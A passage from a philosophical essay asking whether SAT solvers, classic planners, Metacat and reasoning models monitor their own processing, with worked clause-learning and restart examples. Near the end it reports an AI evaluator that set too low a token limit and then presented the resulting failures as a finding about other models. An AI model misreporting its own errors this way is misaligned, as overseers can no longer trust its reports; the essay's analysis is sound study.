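3. It uses the nogood and Anna's attendance as a justification for "the meeting is not on Tuesday".
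4. That node is now in, so "the meeting is on Tuesday" goes out, along with any belief that has no other support.

If Anna later drops out of the project, the justification from step 3 no longer holds and Tuesday becomes available again. The system looks only for assumptions to give up and does not check the deductions it made from them, so it would not detect a faulty computation.

Since the first programs like this were written, people have claimed that they deal with their own thinking. Doyle opens *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (1977) by reporting progress on getting computers to reason about their "own reasoning faculties". He had earlier credited BUILD, a planner that Scott Fahlman published in 1974, with analysing its own goals to get out of dead ends. But the words designers choose are weak evidence that a program monitors itself. Sussman and McDermott had criticised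 Planner for misleading its users with "powerful names whose power is only superficial", and "belief" might be another such name.

The labels themselves provide a better argument. According to Doyle, "in" and "out" describe "conditions of knowledge about reasons for belief", whereas "true" and "false" describe the statement. Two programs could start with the same facts about the same meeting, and a node could be in for one and out for the other because only one had made the relevant deduction. One could object that marking a node "in" is how the program believes something, not how it represents that it believes it. That seems right for ordinary deductions. It is less convincing for assumptions, because the program accepts Tuesday on the grounds that it has no reason to reject it, and that is a fact about the program's own beliefs.

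### A conflict-driven solver at work

Conflict-driven solvers apply similar ideas to a more restricted kind of problem. In a satisfiability problem, each variable can be true or false, and the solver has to find values that meet every condition on a list or else show that no such values exist. Engineers use these solvers to check hardware designs, and they can also handle planning and scheduling. Each condition is a clause, which is a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold. Three clauses are enough to show the method, with $\lnot$ for "not" and $\lor$ for "or":

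$$
\begin{aligned}
&(1)\quad \lnot x \lor \lnot z \lor w\\
&(2)\quad \lnot z \lor \lnot w \lor v\\
&(3)\quad \lnot x \lor \lnot w \lor \lnot v
\end{aligned}
$$

Clause 1, for instance, requires that $x$ is false, $z$ is false, or $w$ is true. Another variable, $y$, matters elsewhere in the problem but doesn't appear in these clauses.

The solver alternates between making a choice and working out what follows. When the current values rule out all but one of a clause's alternatives, the remaining one must hold, so the solver sets its variable to make it true. Each choice starts a new level, which also includes the values that follow from that choice.

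| Level | Choice | Values that follow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x$ true | none |
| 2 | $y$ true | none |
| 3 | $z$ true | $w$ true (clause 1), then $v$ true (clause 2) |

Now clause 3 fails, because $x$, $w$ and $v$ are all true. The solver has recorded which clause forced which value, and it uses this record to work backwards from the failure with a rule of logic called resolution. If one clause contains a variable and another contains its negation, the two together imply a clause made up of all their other alternatives.

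The solver starts with the failed clause. The last value it set was $v$, which clause 2 forced, so it combines clauses 3 and 2:

$$(\lnot x \lor \lnot w \lor \lnot v),\;(\lnot z \lor \lnot w \lor v)\;\Rightarrow\;\lnot x \lor \lnot z \lor \lnot w$$

This still contains two variables from level 3, $z$ and $w$. The solver continues until only one variable from the latest level is left. Clause 1 forced $w$, so it comes next:

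$$(\lnot x \lor \lnot z \lor \lnot w),\;(\lnot x \lor \lnot z \lor w)\;\Rightarrow\;\lnot x \lor \lnot z$$

The result is the learned clause, which rules out making $x$ and $z$ true together. The solver adds it to the list. Since $x$ belongs to level 1 and $z$ to level 3, the solver jumps back to level 1, keeping $x$ and undoing $z$ and the irrelevant $y$. With $x$ true, the learned clause forces $z$ to be false. Clauses 1 and 2 then hold whatever the other values are, and clause 3 only requires that $w$ or $v$ is false.

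A simple backtracking program would have kept $y$ and changed $z$ to false, which works just as well at this point. The learned clause helps later. Without the clause, if the simple program had to change $y$ for some other reason, it would try $z$ true again and reach the same conflict. With twenty irrelevant variables between $x$ and $z$, it could reach that conflict $2^{20}$ (about a million) times.

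Bayardo and Schrag (1997) were among the first to apply these methods to satisfiability, in *Using CSP Look-Back Techniques to Solve Real-World SAT Instances*. They call the methods look-back techniques because they use information about search already done. In one test, on a circuit-diagnosis problem with no solution, their program without look-back failed to finish within ten minutes in any of 100 runs. When they added the ability to jump back past irrelevant choices, it finished in all 100.

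The clause the solver learns is a fact about the problem, even though the solver finds it by examining the record of its own steps to find out what went wrong. Anyone could derive the clause from the three original clauses without searching: if $x$ and $z$ are true, clause 1 makes $w$ true, clause 2 makes $v$ true, and clause 3 fails. The solver's route determined only which of the formula's many consequences it came across. The record of which clause forced which value does describe the run, so using it can look like self-monitoring, but the solver uses it as the four-queens program uses its list of columns, to keep track of what it has done and where to resume. So although clause learning is probably the most impressive thing these solvers do, it is a weak reason to reject the second premise.

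### Restarts in Glucose

Restarts are a more promising example for the view that solvers monitor themselves. When a solver restarts, it discards its current values and begins the search again, but it usually keeps its learned clauses, its scores for which variable to choose next, and a record of promising values. Zhang, Chen and Cai (2024), in *Revisiting Restarts of CDCL*, note that modern solvers may restart hundreds of times a second. (CDCL stands for conflict-driven clause learning, the method in the example above.)

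Solvers restart because an unlucky early choice can trap them in an unproductive part of the search. Zhang and colleagues took problems that a strong solver called Kissat-MAB could already solve and ran it on each one 100 times, with the variables in a different random order each time. For a third of the problems that had solutions, at least one of these orders made the solver at least 32 times faster.

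It is hard to know when a solver should restart. It can restart after a fixed number of conflicts or follow a pattern such as the Luby sequence (1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, multiplied by some base length). Audemard, Katsirelos and Simon (2009), in *GLUCOSE 1.1*, remark that using the Luby sequence amounts to admitting that "we don't know when to restart". Glucose instead restarts based on the quality of the clauses it has learned.

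Its measure of quality is the literal block distance, or LBD, which is the number of different levels among a clause's variables when the solver learns the clause. In the example, $\lnot x \lor \lnot z$ has an LBD of 2, because $x$ belongs to level 1 and $z$ to level 3. Clauses of the same length can have different LBDs. If a clause's five variables come from levels 3, 3, 7, 7 and 12, its LBD is 3. If they come from levels 2, 5, 8, 11 and 12, its LBD is 5.

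A clause with a low LBD is likely to become useful again soon, because it spans only a few levels and variables on the same level often get their values together. Audemard and Simon (2009), in *Predicting Learnt Clauses Quality in Modern SAT Solvers*, tested the measure by using it to decide which learned clauses an existing solver, MiniSat, should delete to save memory. With this change alone, MiniSat solved 79 of 100 benchmark problems within the time limit, up from 70.

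Biere and Fröhlich (2015), in *Evaluating CDCL Restart Schemes*, set out how Glucose uses the measure to time its restarts. If $t_i$ is the LBD of the clause learned at the $i$-th conflict, then at conflict $n$ the solver restarts if

$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=n-49}^{n} t_i \;>\; 1.25 \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i$$

and at least 50 conflicts have passed since the last restart. In words, the average LBD of the last 50 clauses has to be more than 25% above the average for the whole run. Suppose that after 10,000 conflicts the LBDs add up to 80,000. The long-run average is 8, so the threshold is 10. If the last 50 LBDs add up to 530, their average is 10.6 and the solver restarts. If they add up to 480, the average is 9.6 and it carries on.

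Later versions of Glucose block a restart if the number of variables with values is well above its average over the last 5,000 conflicts, because the solver may then be close to a solution.

Biere and Fröhlich tested several restart rules in their own solver, Lingeling, on 300 problems from a 2014 competition. The table shows how many problems it solved with each rule within 1,000 seconds. The last row is their variant of the Glucose rule, which gives more weight to recent clauses.

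| Restart rule | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Every 128 conflicts | 163 |
| Every 256 conflicts (best fixed interval) | 168 |
| Luby sequence, best base length | 168 |
| Variant of the Glucose rule | 181 |

The variant averaged 186 conflicts between restarts, which lies between the two fixed intervals in the table, yet it solved more problems than either. So the gain probably comes from when the solver restarts, not simply how often. Biere and Fröhlich also calculated that a solver could solve 180 problems if it used the best fixed interval for each family of problems, chosen with hindsight. The statistic was therefore about as useful as knowing in advance which interval suited each family.

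A solver's information about its past activity is far from a complete guide to how the search is going. When Zhang and colleagues had Kissat-MAB erase its variable-choice scores at regular intervals, regardless of the state of the search, it solved 281 of 400 competition problems instead of 272. If the solver could reliably detect when it was stuck, resetting on a timer would presumably help it less. Audemard and Simon joke on one of their slides that a solver "doesn't know where it is", though it has plenty of information about its past activity.

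### Whether a signal describes the problem or the solver

Whether a restart counts as self-monitoring depends on what the statistic represents. *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (Shea, Boldt and colleagues, 2014) defines a control process as metacognitive if it uses a representation of a property of a cognitive process. This definition suits the case because it is deliberately undemanding. It still excludes control that relies only on representations of goals or the value of the options.

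Shea and colleagues give the example of a group of neurons whose average firing rate represents the length of a line. The variance in their firing rates indicates how far the neurons agree, and therefore how reliable the estimate is. If the brain uses this variance to set how much influence the estimate has, Shea and colleagues count that as metacognition. This is very close to the weighting of the senses that Nagel thought would not be metacognitive "in anyone's books".

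To apply the definition to a solver, we need to tell whether a signal describes the search or the problem. Roughly, a signal describes the search if it could have been different for the same formula and current values, had the solver reached those values through different steps.

| Signal | Could another route change it? | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| A clause has failed | No | The solver analyses the conflict and jumps back |
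| A learned clause | Another route might lead to a different clause, but could not make this one false | The solver avoids the combinations it rules out |
| Number of conflicts since the last restart | Yes | A solver with a fixed schedule restarts |
| Recent LBD compared with the long-run average | Yes | Glucose restarts |
| How often each variable has figured in recent conflicts | Yes | The solver chooses its next variable |

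The LBD comparison passes this test, and the solver acts on it. Unlike the four-queens program, the comparison also meets Hampton's condition that the controlling information must not already be in the stimulus, because whether the last 50 learned clauses were worse than usual cannot be determined from the formula and the current values.

Strictly speaking, the conflict counter also qualifies as self-monitoring, because the earlier definition covers tracking either the state or the quality of one's own processing. A solver that restarts every 256 conflicts responds to how long it has been searching. Unlike the LBD comparison, though, the counter gives no information about whether the search is going well.

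A sceptic could object that the LBD comparison varies with the search without representing anything about it, just as the depth of tread on a tyre varies with how far the car has gone without representing the distance. One answer comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a representation gets its content from its function. In *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, Pain and Mann (2024) describe a representation as something that one device produces and another acts on, where the two have the function of cooperating. That function can come from explicit design as well as from natural selection or learning.

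Pain and Mann are writing about brains, but the description also fits Glucose well. The code that learns clauses produces the LBD scores, and the restart routine acts on them. The designers added the comparison so that the solver would leave stretches of search in which it was learning little of value. The signal can also be wrong. Restarts can do harm on problems that have solutions, and the designers added the blocking rule because the solver might be close to a solution when the comparison triggers a restart. Because the signal can give a false alarm, there is a much stronger case that it represents the search than that the tread on a tyre represents distance.

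A teleosemantic theory also answers the worry that the purpose belongs to the programmer, because on such a theory a purpose that comes from design is as good as one that comes from evolution. It doesn't matter that people wrote Glucose's restart rule by hand, although solvers can also use restart rules learned from data.

Some solvers go further and keep track of how well their own subprograms work, which Dehaene and colleagues required of their self-monitoring car. Kissat-MAB, which won the main track of a 2021 solver competition, does this on a small scale. It has two methods for choosing the next variable and switches between them using a multi-armed bandit, a standard technique that scores each option by its past results and favours the one that has been doing better. Nobody seems to have regarded this as a step towards machine consciousness.

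### Prediction errors and representing that something is unknown

Shea had already defended an even more generous view in 2012, in a paper about reward prediction errors. An animal that is learning which options are worthwhile can store an estimate $V$ of how much reward an option brings. When it receives a reward $r$, it updates the estimate:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how fast the animal learns. If the animal expects 4 drops of juice and gets 10, the prediction error $r - V$ is 6, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the new estimate is 4.6. Shea argues that the error signal is a metarepresentation. He and his colleagues write in a later paper that such a signal can represent the reliability of one of the system's other representations and cause the system to revise it. In this example, the error signal indicates that the stored estimate was too low.

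One could also read the signal as representing that there was more juice than usual. Pain and Mann take prediction errors to represent the discrepancy between a prediction and the state of affairs it predicts, so the signal is about both the prediction and the world. On either their reading or Shea's, the signal is partly about one of the animal's own representations.

The same arithmetic appears in the solver. In Biere and Fröhlich's variant of the Glucose rule, each new clause with LBD $t$ changes a running average $s$ as follows:

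$$s_{\text{new}} = s + \alpha\,(t - s)$$

The solver keeps two such averages, a fast one with $\alpha = 1/32$ and a slow one with a much smaller $\alpha$, and restarts when the fast one is more than 15% above the slow one. If $r - V$ is a metarepresentation in the animal, it is hard to see why $t - s$ isn't one in the solver. The case for the solver even seems stronger, because it estimates a feature of its own search, whereas the animal estimates how much juice there will be.

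This standard for metarepresentation is very easy to meet. Biere and Fröhlich point out that financial analysts use the same kind of average for share prices. A spreadsheet that smooths prices in this way also computes the difference between a stored estimate and the latest figure, and uses it to correct the estimate. Someone who follows Shea could also require that other parts of the system respond to the error, as they do in animals, where certain neurons carry the prediction error to other parts of the brain. This restriction is sensible, but it would exclude $t - s$, which only adjusts one number in the solver and is then discarded. The solver's best candidate for metarepresentation would again be the comparison between the two averages, which does affect the rest of the program.

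Carruthers has also become more willing to find metacognition in simple systems. In 2022, he and David Williams distinguished two forms. Model-based metacognition uses at least a simplified model of one's own mind, and they think the behavioural tests used with animals provide no evidence of it. Model-free metacognition represents a mental state or process without any such model. They defend two examples of the model-free form in animals. The first is a representation with the content *unknown*, which they find in curiosity, in interest, and in the signals that accompany a failed search of memory. The second is a signal whose strength represents how heavily an animal is using its executive resources, and which the animal uses to decide how much mental effort to make.

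Both of Carruthers and Williams's examples have rough counterparts in search programs. In Doyle's 1976 proposal, a fact is marked UNKNOWN when the program can support neither the fact nor its negation, and the program can adopt a default assumption when it has no evidence against it. Glucose's comparison is a single quantity that reflects how the search is going and affects whether the solver continues, without a model of a mind. Judged only by the structure of the examples, these programs seem to qualify as self-monitoring.

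But their examples involve more than structure. Curiosity makes an animal explore, and the effort signal affects whether a task seems worth the trouble. Doyle's UNKNOWN only permits certain deductions and doesn't prompt the program to find anything out. Someone could reasonably hold that a signal counts as metacognition only if it matters to the animal in some such way. But this comes close to requiring the conscious feelings in Proust's account, and it raises the same difficulty about applying the requirement to machines.

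### The price of counting solvers as self-monitoring

If Glucose monitors itself, so do many other programs. Many chess programs spend longer on a move when their preferred choice keeps changing. An operating system may raise the priority of a task that has been waiting too long. The earlier example of fly-swatting showed that a definition of metacognition was too broad, and one could make the same objection here.

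However, the view is less permissive than it looks, because it excludes the four-queens program, thermostats, learned clauses and the car's low-fuel light. Self-monitoring may still turn out to be common on this view, but that isn't an objection in itself. Memory is common in machines too, and that is no reason to deny that they have it.

The more serious problem is that self-monitoring of this sort is weak evidence of self-awareness. Nothing in Glucose marks the clauses it averages as its own. Solvers that run in parallel often share learned clauses. If a programmer fed one solver the LBD scores of its neighbour, the restart routine would work in the same way, restarting one search because another was going badly. The statistic is about the solver's own search only because of how the programmer connected the parts. If minimal self-awareness requires a system to distinguish itself from anything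 else, even crudely, Glucose does not have it.

People who think self-monitoring is enough for minimal self-awareness can consistently accept that Glucose has been minimally self-aware for years, but this makes the same claim about reasoning models much less interesting. Others will decide that self-monitoring is not enough, in which case showing that a reasoning model monitors itself would not settle whether it is self-aware in any sense.

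Shea and colleagues suggest one way a reasoning model could still differ from a solver. They divide metacognition into two systems. System 1 works automatically within one individual. They find it in many animals and think simple reinforcement learning could produce it. System 2 puts some of the same information into a form that one person can share with another. For instance, two people trying to make out a faint shape do better if they can tell each other how confident they are, because they can give more weight to the more confident observer. Shea and colleagues think only humans are likely to have system 2.

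On this scheme, Glucose has system 1 metacognition at most. When a reasoning model writes "I'm not sure about this step", the sentence looks like a system 2 report. But system 2 reports are supposed to draw on signals about the person's own processing, or at least on inferences from such signals. A model that had only learned when people tend to write such sentences would produce them without drawing on either.

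The second premise holds up better than its critics might expect. It concerns detecting that a path has failed and going back, which a conflict-driven solver does using facts about the formula. Glucose's restarts differ because the solver can abandon a path that has not failed. So one can hold that retreating from a dead end is not self-monitoring and also that some search programs monitor themselves.

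The implications for reasoning models depend on which of these behaviours their revisions resemble. If R1 drops an assumption because it contradicts something in the problem, the revision resembles backtracking, and the argument from search programs applies as before. If R1 drops an approach because several hundred words of algebra have brought it no closer to a solution, the revision more closely resembles a restart. The older programs would then support the claim that the model monitors itself, provided that something in the model tracks its lack of progress, as the LBD comparison does in Glucose.

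## Does flexibility make the difference?

A reasoning model might abandon an approach after several hundred words of fruitless algebra, even though nobody programmed it to go back at that point. It might also drop an assumption because a sum has to be odd, or reread the question because the answer came too easily. The four-queens program goes back for only one reason. The model's flexibility is probably the most natural reason to reject the third premise of the argument from search programs, which says that revision in a reasoning model is the same kind of process as retreat in a search program.

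The range of tasks current models can do strengthens the case. OpenAI's 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. It also reports leading results in software engineering, cybersecurity and computer use. No programmer could list everything that might go wrong in all these tasks. If the model still backtracks when it should, it seems to need some general way of telling that its work is going badly, which sounds a lot like self-monitoring.

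People also treat rigid behaviour as evidence of a lack of self-monitoring, and their standard example is a digger wasp that stocks its burrow with paralysed crickets. The wasp leaves a cricket at the entrance, goes in alone to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. When the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short way off during the inspection, the wasp brought it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. He did this forty times with one wasp, and it never skipped the inspection. The wasp behaved as if it had no record of what it had just done. Fabre later repeated the experiment with another colony, where the wasps soon dragged the cricket straight in, but retellings tend to leave this out.

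### Four meanings of flexibility

The word "flexible" can refer to at least four abilities here:

- working on many kinds of problem
- choosing how far to go back
- recognising trouble that nobody listed in advance
- inventing a new approach

The table gives a rough score for each. The planner in the third row is a 1970s program that could repair its own plans.

| | Kinds of problem | How far back | Unlisted trouble | New approaches |
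|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | Any that someone can encode as a series of choices | Always the latest choice | No | No |
| Conflict-driven solver | Any that someone can encode as clauses | As far as the conflict requires | Only a general lack of progress, in solvers like Glucose | No |
| Plan-repairing planner | One domain at a time | To the choice that caused the failure | No, only the expected types | New procedures from familiar parts |
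| Reasoning model | Most that people can put into words | Anywhere, sometimes for no visible reason | Sometimes | Yes, but unevenly |

Reasoning models can work on many kinds of problem, but this breadth doesn't explain why they revise their approach. Depth-first search is also extremely general, once a person has encoded the problem. Not needing that help is a real advantage of reasoning models, but ordinary language models don't need it either. Those models cover much the same subjects, yet they tend to stick to a single approach even when it fails.

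The older programs are fairly good at choosing how far to go back. A conflict-driven solver can use the failure itself to work out how far to jump, skipping irrelevant choices. A reasoning model can return to any earlier point. DeepSeek's model went back to the original equation in its "aha moment", but nothing was visibly wrong with the algebra it abandoned. The case for reasoning models therefore has to rest on their ability to respond to kinds of trouble that nobody listed in advance and to try new approaches.

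### Planners that repaired their own plans

Sussman's *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973) presented HACKER, a program that improved at problem solving with practice. HACKER kept a library of procedures, indexed by the types of problem they suited. If none applied, it wrote a new one from its general knowledge of the subject and of programming, and it could generalise that procedure and add it to the library.

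A new procedure often contained a bug. Suppose blocks A, B and C are on a table and the task is to build a tower with A on B and B on C. The program treats these as two independent goals and starts by putting A on B. To put B on C, it must first clear the top of B, so it takes A off and undoes the first goal. HACKER had a category for bugs in which preparing for one goal undoes another, and the repair is to reverse the order of the goals.

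Sussman called the method "debugging almost-right plans". Sacerdoti explains in *Automatic Problem Solving* (1981) that it can take less work to produce a roughly correct plan and fix it than to get everything right at the first attempt. Sussman had already gone further in a 1977 paper, *Electrical Design*, which treated the creation and removal of bugs as an unavoidable part of solving a complex problem.

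HACKER's repairs look more like a reasoning model's revisions than the four-queens program's backtracking does, because HACKER keeps most of the plan and changes the part that is wrong. But it does badly on types of bug for which it has no listed remedy. According to Sacerdoti, the method works because well-chosen simplifications produce only a few types of bug, and the programmer can supply a remedy for each.

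Scott Fahlman's planner, which designed structures out of blocks, had similar limits. It attached a routine called a "gripe handler" to each choice. When a plan failed, the program produced a description of the failure and ran the handlers from the latest choice to the earliest, to see whether any could suggest a specific fix.

These programs examined their plans, and a plan with the same fault would presumably have needed the same repair wherever it came from. In *Plan Debugging in an Intentional System* (1991), Collins, Birnbaum and colleagues wanted a system to "debug the planner, not just the plan". They gave a game-playing program a model of its own components and tested it on chess.

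The program had one set of rules for recognising threats and another for deciding where on the board to look. To save effort, it looked only for threats from the piece that had just moved. In one game the opponent advanced a pawn, which opened a line for a bishop to attack the program's rook. The program missed the threat, captured a pawn with its knight and lost the rook. It then diagnosed the failure as follows:

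1. It retrieved the prediction that had turned out false, namely that taking the pawn was worth more than blocking any threat.
2. It traced the prediction back to two assumptions about itself. One was that it had a rule for every kind of threat, and the other was that it had applied its rules to the right parts of the board.
3. It ran all its threat rules again over the whole board. This time they found the bishop's attack, so the threat rules were fine and the fault lay in where it had looked.
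4. It added a new rule about where to look.

After this, attacks of this kind no longer worked against the program, whichever pieces were involved. It had used explicit assumptions about its own abilities to correct something like its own attention. That is a stronger case of self-monitoring than anything in Glucose. But the test covered only one board game, and the researchers had written the self-model that the program used to identify which components might be at fault.

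### Copycat's loop and Metacat's way out

Copycat, a program by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell, solves analogy puzzles about strings of letters, such as "If abc changes to abd, what should xyz change to?" Copycat usually tries to replace z with the next letter, but its alphabet ends there. It then has to try something else, but it often repeats the same attempt, sometimes about as many times as Fabre moved the cricket. Marshall (2002) reports in *Metacat* that Copycat may do this thirty or forty times before it stumbles on another answer, such as xyd.

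Copycat is more flexible than a simple search program. Many small routines propose and destroy interpretations of the letters, partly at random. A number called the temperature controls how random they are, and it falls as the program finds more structure in the puzzle. Marshall considers this a very crude form of self-watching, because the temperature reflects the results of the program's own actions. But a single number can't show that the program has failed in the same way before.

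Marshall's extension, Metacat, keeps a record of the main events in each run. One run on the xyz puzzle took 1,558 small steps, which the record reduced to twelve events. With each event, Metacat stores the ideas most active at the time, such as the idea that letters in the same position correspond. The same kind of routine looks for patterns in both the letters and this record. The more often a failure recurs, the more likely a routine is to detect the repetition and suppress an idea that the failures share. In the xyz puzzle, this can lead Metacat to match a with z and arrive at the mirror-image answer, wyz. If Metacat keeps suppressing ideas without making progress, another routine can end the run.

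Marshall describes a run in which Metacat had to work out what abbbc should change to if eqe changes to qeq. Metacat interpreted the change as swapping letters, which makes no sense for three different letters. It first failed at around step 1,100 and kept trying the same swap until step 4,280, when a routine detected the repetition. Three rounds of suppression failed to get it past the obstacle, and at step 5,933 the program printed "this is getting boring, I can't think of anything else to try" and stopped. It had already constructed a less abstract rule that would have given the answer qeeeq, so monitoring alone did not make it succeed.

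The message is not evidence that the program was bored. *Metacat Home Page* (Marshall, 2016) describes a setting, "Eliza mode", that controls the tone of the program's commentary. Switching it off makes the commentary more neutral, including text already on the screen, but doesn't change the events of the run.

Metacat needs the record, however, to detect that it is repeating itself, because the letters in the puzzle are identical on the first attempt and the fortieth. In this respect it satisfies Hampton's condition. It also supports the case for flexibility, since tracking its own activity lets it escape loops that trap Copycat.

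### Reversals in a model that reasons without text

A reasoning model's revisions might be imitations of how people write about changing their minds. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a model for which this is less of a worry, because it does its intermediate reasoning without writing anything. The model, Huginn-0125, has 3.5 billion parameters and passes its internal state repeatedly through the same four layers:

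$$h_i = R(h_{i-1}), \qquad p_i = \operatorname{softmax}(C(h_i))$$

Here $h_0$ is the encoded question, $R$ is the repeated block of layers and $h_i$ is the state after $i$ passes. The final layers, $C$, turn $h_i$ into $p_i$, the probabilities of the possible next tokens. The number of passes varied at random during training, so the final layers learned to work with the state after any number of passes. Cui and Ye could therefore see which answer the model would have given if it had stopped after each of 30 passes.

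Cui and Ye wrote 260 multiple-choice questions with four options and ran each with the options in 25 different orders. One question states that starfish aren't fish and then asks how to classify them. The model's leading option was at first "fish" and later "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a reversal whenever one option led for at least three passes in a row and another option later did the same and became the final answer. They found reversals in 32% of cases.

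Cui and Ye also measured how similar in meaning each wrong option, or distractor, was to the question. The abandoned answer was the most similar distractor in 72% of reversals, the second most similar in 22% and the least similar in 6%. They compare the 72% with a chance level of 25%, for four options. A third seems a fairer baseline, since these figures cover only the three distractors and add up to 100%, but 72% is far above that too. In 52% of reversals, the model ended on the correct answer.

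Cui and Ye describe the model as able "to be wrong, notice, and recover". The results clearly show the model being wrong, and often show it recovering, but they also suggest an explanation that doesn't involve noticing. The early passes may favour whatever resembles the question, while later passes bring in more relevant information. Similarly, the lead in an election count can change without anyone detecting a mistake, if the districts counted first favour one candidate and those counted last favour another. Anyone who knows the districts could predict the change.

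This explanation resembles Dehaene and colleagues' proposal that evidence keeps accumulating after a person decides. But people also produce an error signal, and Cui and Ye measured only the change of lead. To show that detecting an error caused the reversals, someone would have to find a signal inside the model that responds to the conflict, suppress it, and see whether the reversals stop.

Cui and Ye's other results don't establish the cause either. Cases with a reversal had 34% higher accuracy than the rest, and they conclude that the model is more accurate because it revises. But they didn't test this by preventing reversals. A question with a tempting distractor that the model can rule out will tend to produce both a reversal and a correct answer, while a question beyond the model's knowledge may produce neither.

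The model also took 54% more passes to settle when the distractors were plausible than when they were obviously irrelevant. When none of the options was correct, its probabilities stayed spread out. Cui and Ye take this to mean that the model recognises its uncertainty and that its search ends only when it finds something. But self-monitoring requires a system to use what it tracks, and they ran all 30 passes on every question, so the uncertainty had no effect on when the model stopped.

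### Early commitment to a poor approach

Other evidence suggests that models are less flexible than their revisions make them look. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, discuss the prefix dominance trap, in which a model commits early to a poor line of reasoning and seldom recovers. They cite experiments by Luo and colleagues in which a poor start lowered models' performance by nearly 20%, and later checking rarely helped.

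More recent models have a similar weakness in open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and reused existing ideas.

Models have a mixed record of finding new approaches. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, so models can do more than repeat what they have seen. But Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one in a new paper they had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gains, even though the models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

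A model that behaves rigidly may still have information about how its work is going. Oh and Gobet cite research that finds signals of confidence inside language models, and suggest that these signals may not reach whatever controls the next step. A person can likewise feel that an approach is hopeless and carry on with it. But a signal that has no influence doesn't amount to self-monitoring. If Oh and Gobet are right, models that persist with a bad start have some of what self-monitoring requires but don't use it.

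### What a flexible system has to track

Even if reasoning models were as flexible as their admirers believe, it wouldn't follow that they monitor themselves. A flexible system can respond to a wide range of situations, but it may do so without tracking its own processing. For example, a satnav can recover from any wrong turn, even one nobody anticipated, by working out a new route from wherever the car is. It needs information about the car and the roads to do this, but none about its own route-finding.

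Fabre's wasp could become more flexible in the same way. If each inspection left a scent in the burrow, and a wasp that found fresh scent at the entrance dragged the cricket straight in, Fabre's trick would work only once. But the wasp would be tracking the state of the burrow. Conversely, Collins and colleagues' program tracked its own attention while playing a board game. The psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell also seems to have distinguished flexibility from self-monitoring. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) lists flexible behaviour and self-awareness as separate items among his criteria for a model of the mind.

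Inventing a new approach doesn't require self-monitoring either. Evolution has produced a great many original designs through variation and selection, and it monitors nothing.

Trouble that nobody listed in advance is harder to dismiss. A system can recognise trouble from the problem alone only if it has some description of what to look for. Without one, the trouble may show up only in its effects on the system's own work, such as repeated failures or a lack of progress. When Metacat's routines stop building new interpretations, for example, there is no particular fault to identify, and Marshall notes that the cause may be something missing rather than something wrong. The program can still respond because it measures how recently it built its latest structures, so Marshall did not have to list the possible causes.

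This is the best argument from flexibility to self-monitoring, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to. A good test of the answer can also catch trouble that nobody listed. In the invented trace, multiplying 19 by 12 to see whether the result is 228 would expose almost any earlier slip, yet it checks only the numbers. Training may also have given the model the equivalent of a very long list, through countless examples of people running into difficulties. So catching unlisted trouble is evidence of self-monitoring only when the system has no way to test the result and hasn't learned to recognise that kind of trouble from the problem itself.

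Research tasks often meet the first of these conditions, and the models' record on them is uneven. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra evaluated other models. It allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The failures were visible in the results, but GPT-6 Astra didn't connect them to the token limit it had set. Collins and colleagues' program made that kind of connection in chess, using a self-model that its designers had written. One error doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra never makes such connections, but a system that keeps track of its own part in the work ought to avoid this mistake.

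Reasoning models have something like Metacat's record, since their earlier attempts remain in the text. A model that has tried the same substitution three times can find all three attempts there. But R1's rumination, in which it keeps returning to formulations it has already considered, looks more like Copycat's loop than Metacat's escape from one. When a model does break out of such a loop, it may be responding to the repetition in the text, as it could if someone else had written it, or to some effect of the failures on its own computation. We can't tell which from its flexibility alone.

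## Does learning when to revise make the difference?

A programmer wrote the rule that sends the four-queens program back to an earlier row, but nobody wrote such a rule for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-AI rewarded correct final answers, and R1 used the word "wait" more often as training went on. If R1 now goes back at certain moments because doing so used to lead to correct answers, its trigger seems to be its own in a way that the programmer's rule is not the four-queens program's own. That would be a reason to reject the third premise of the argument from search programs, that revision is the same kind of process as retreat.

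### Dretske's account of learned indicators

The philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of meaning suits this argument well. It starts from the idea of indication, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains with one of Dretske's examples. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, as long as it never rings otherwise. If people started making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels began to ring them, the ringing would no longer indicate that someone is at the door.

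Representation must be more than indication, because a representation can be wrong. Dretske's solution was that a representation has the *function* of indicating something, and things sometimes fail to perform their functions. A designer can supply that function, as when an engineer puts a metal strip in a thermostat to indicate the temperature. But the strip's meaning then depends on the engineer. Dretske wanted cases where the function depends on nobody's intentions, and he found them in learning.

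Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's conditions roughly as follows:

1. Some type of internal state is correlated with a feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system already enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The pellets taste good, so the bird learns to peck whenever it is in that state. From then on, the state has the function of indicating red pellets, although nobody gave it that function.

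The same could happen in a reasoning model. Suppose that a model sometimes enters an internal state R, and that its attempts have the following chances of ending in a correct answer (the numbers are invented):

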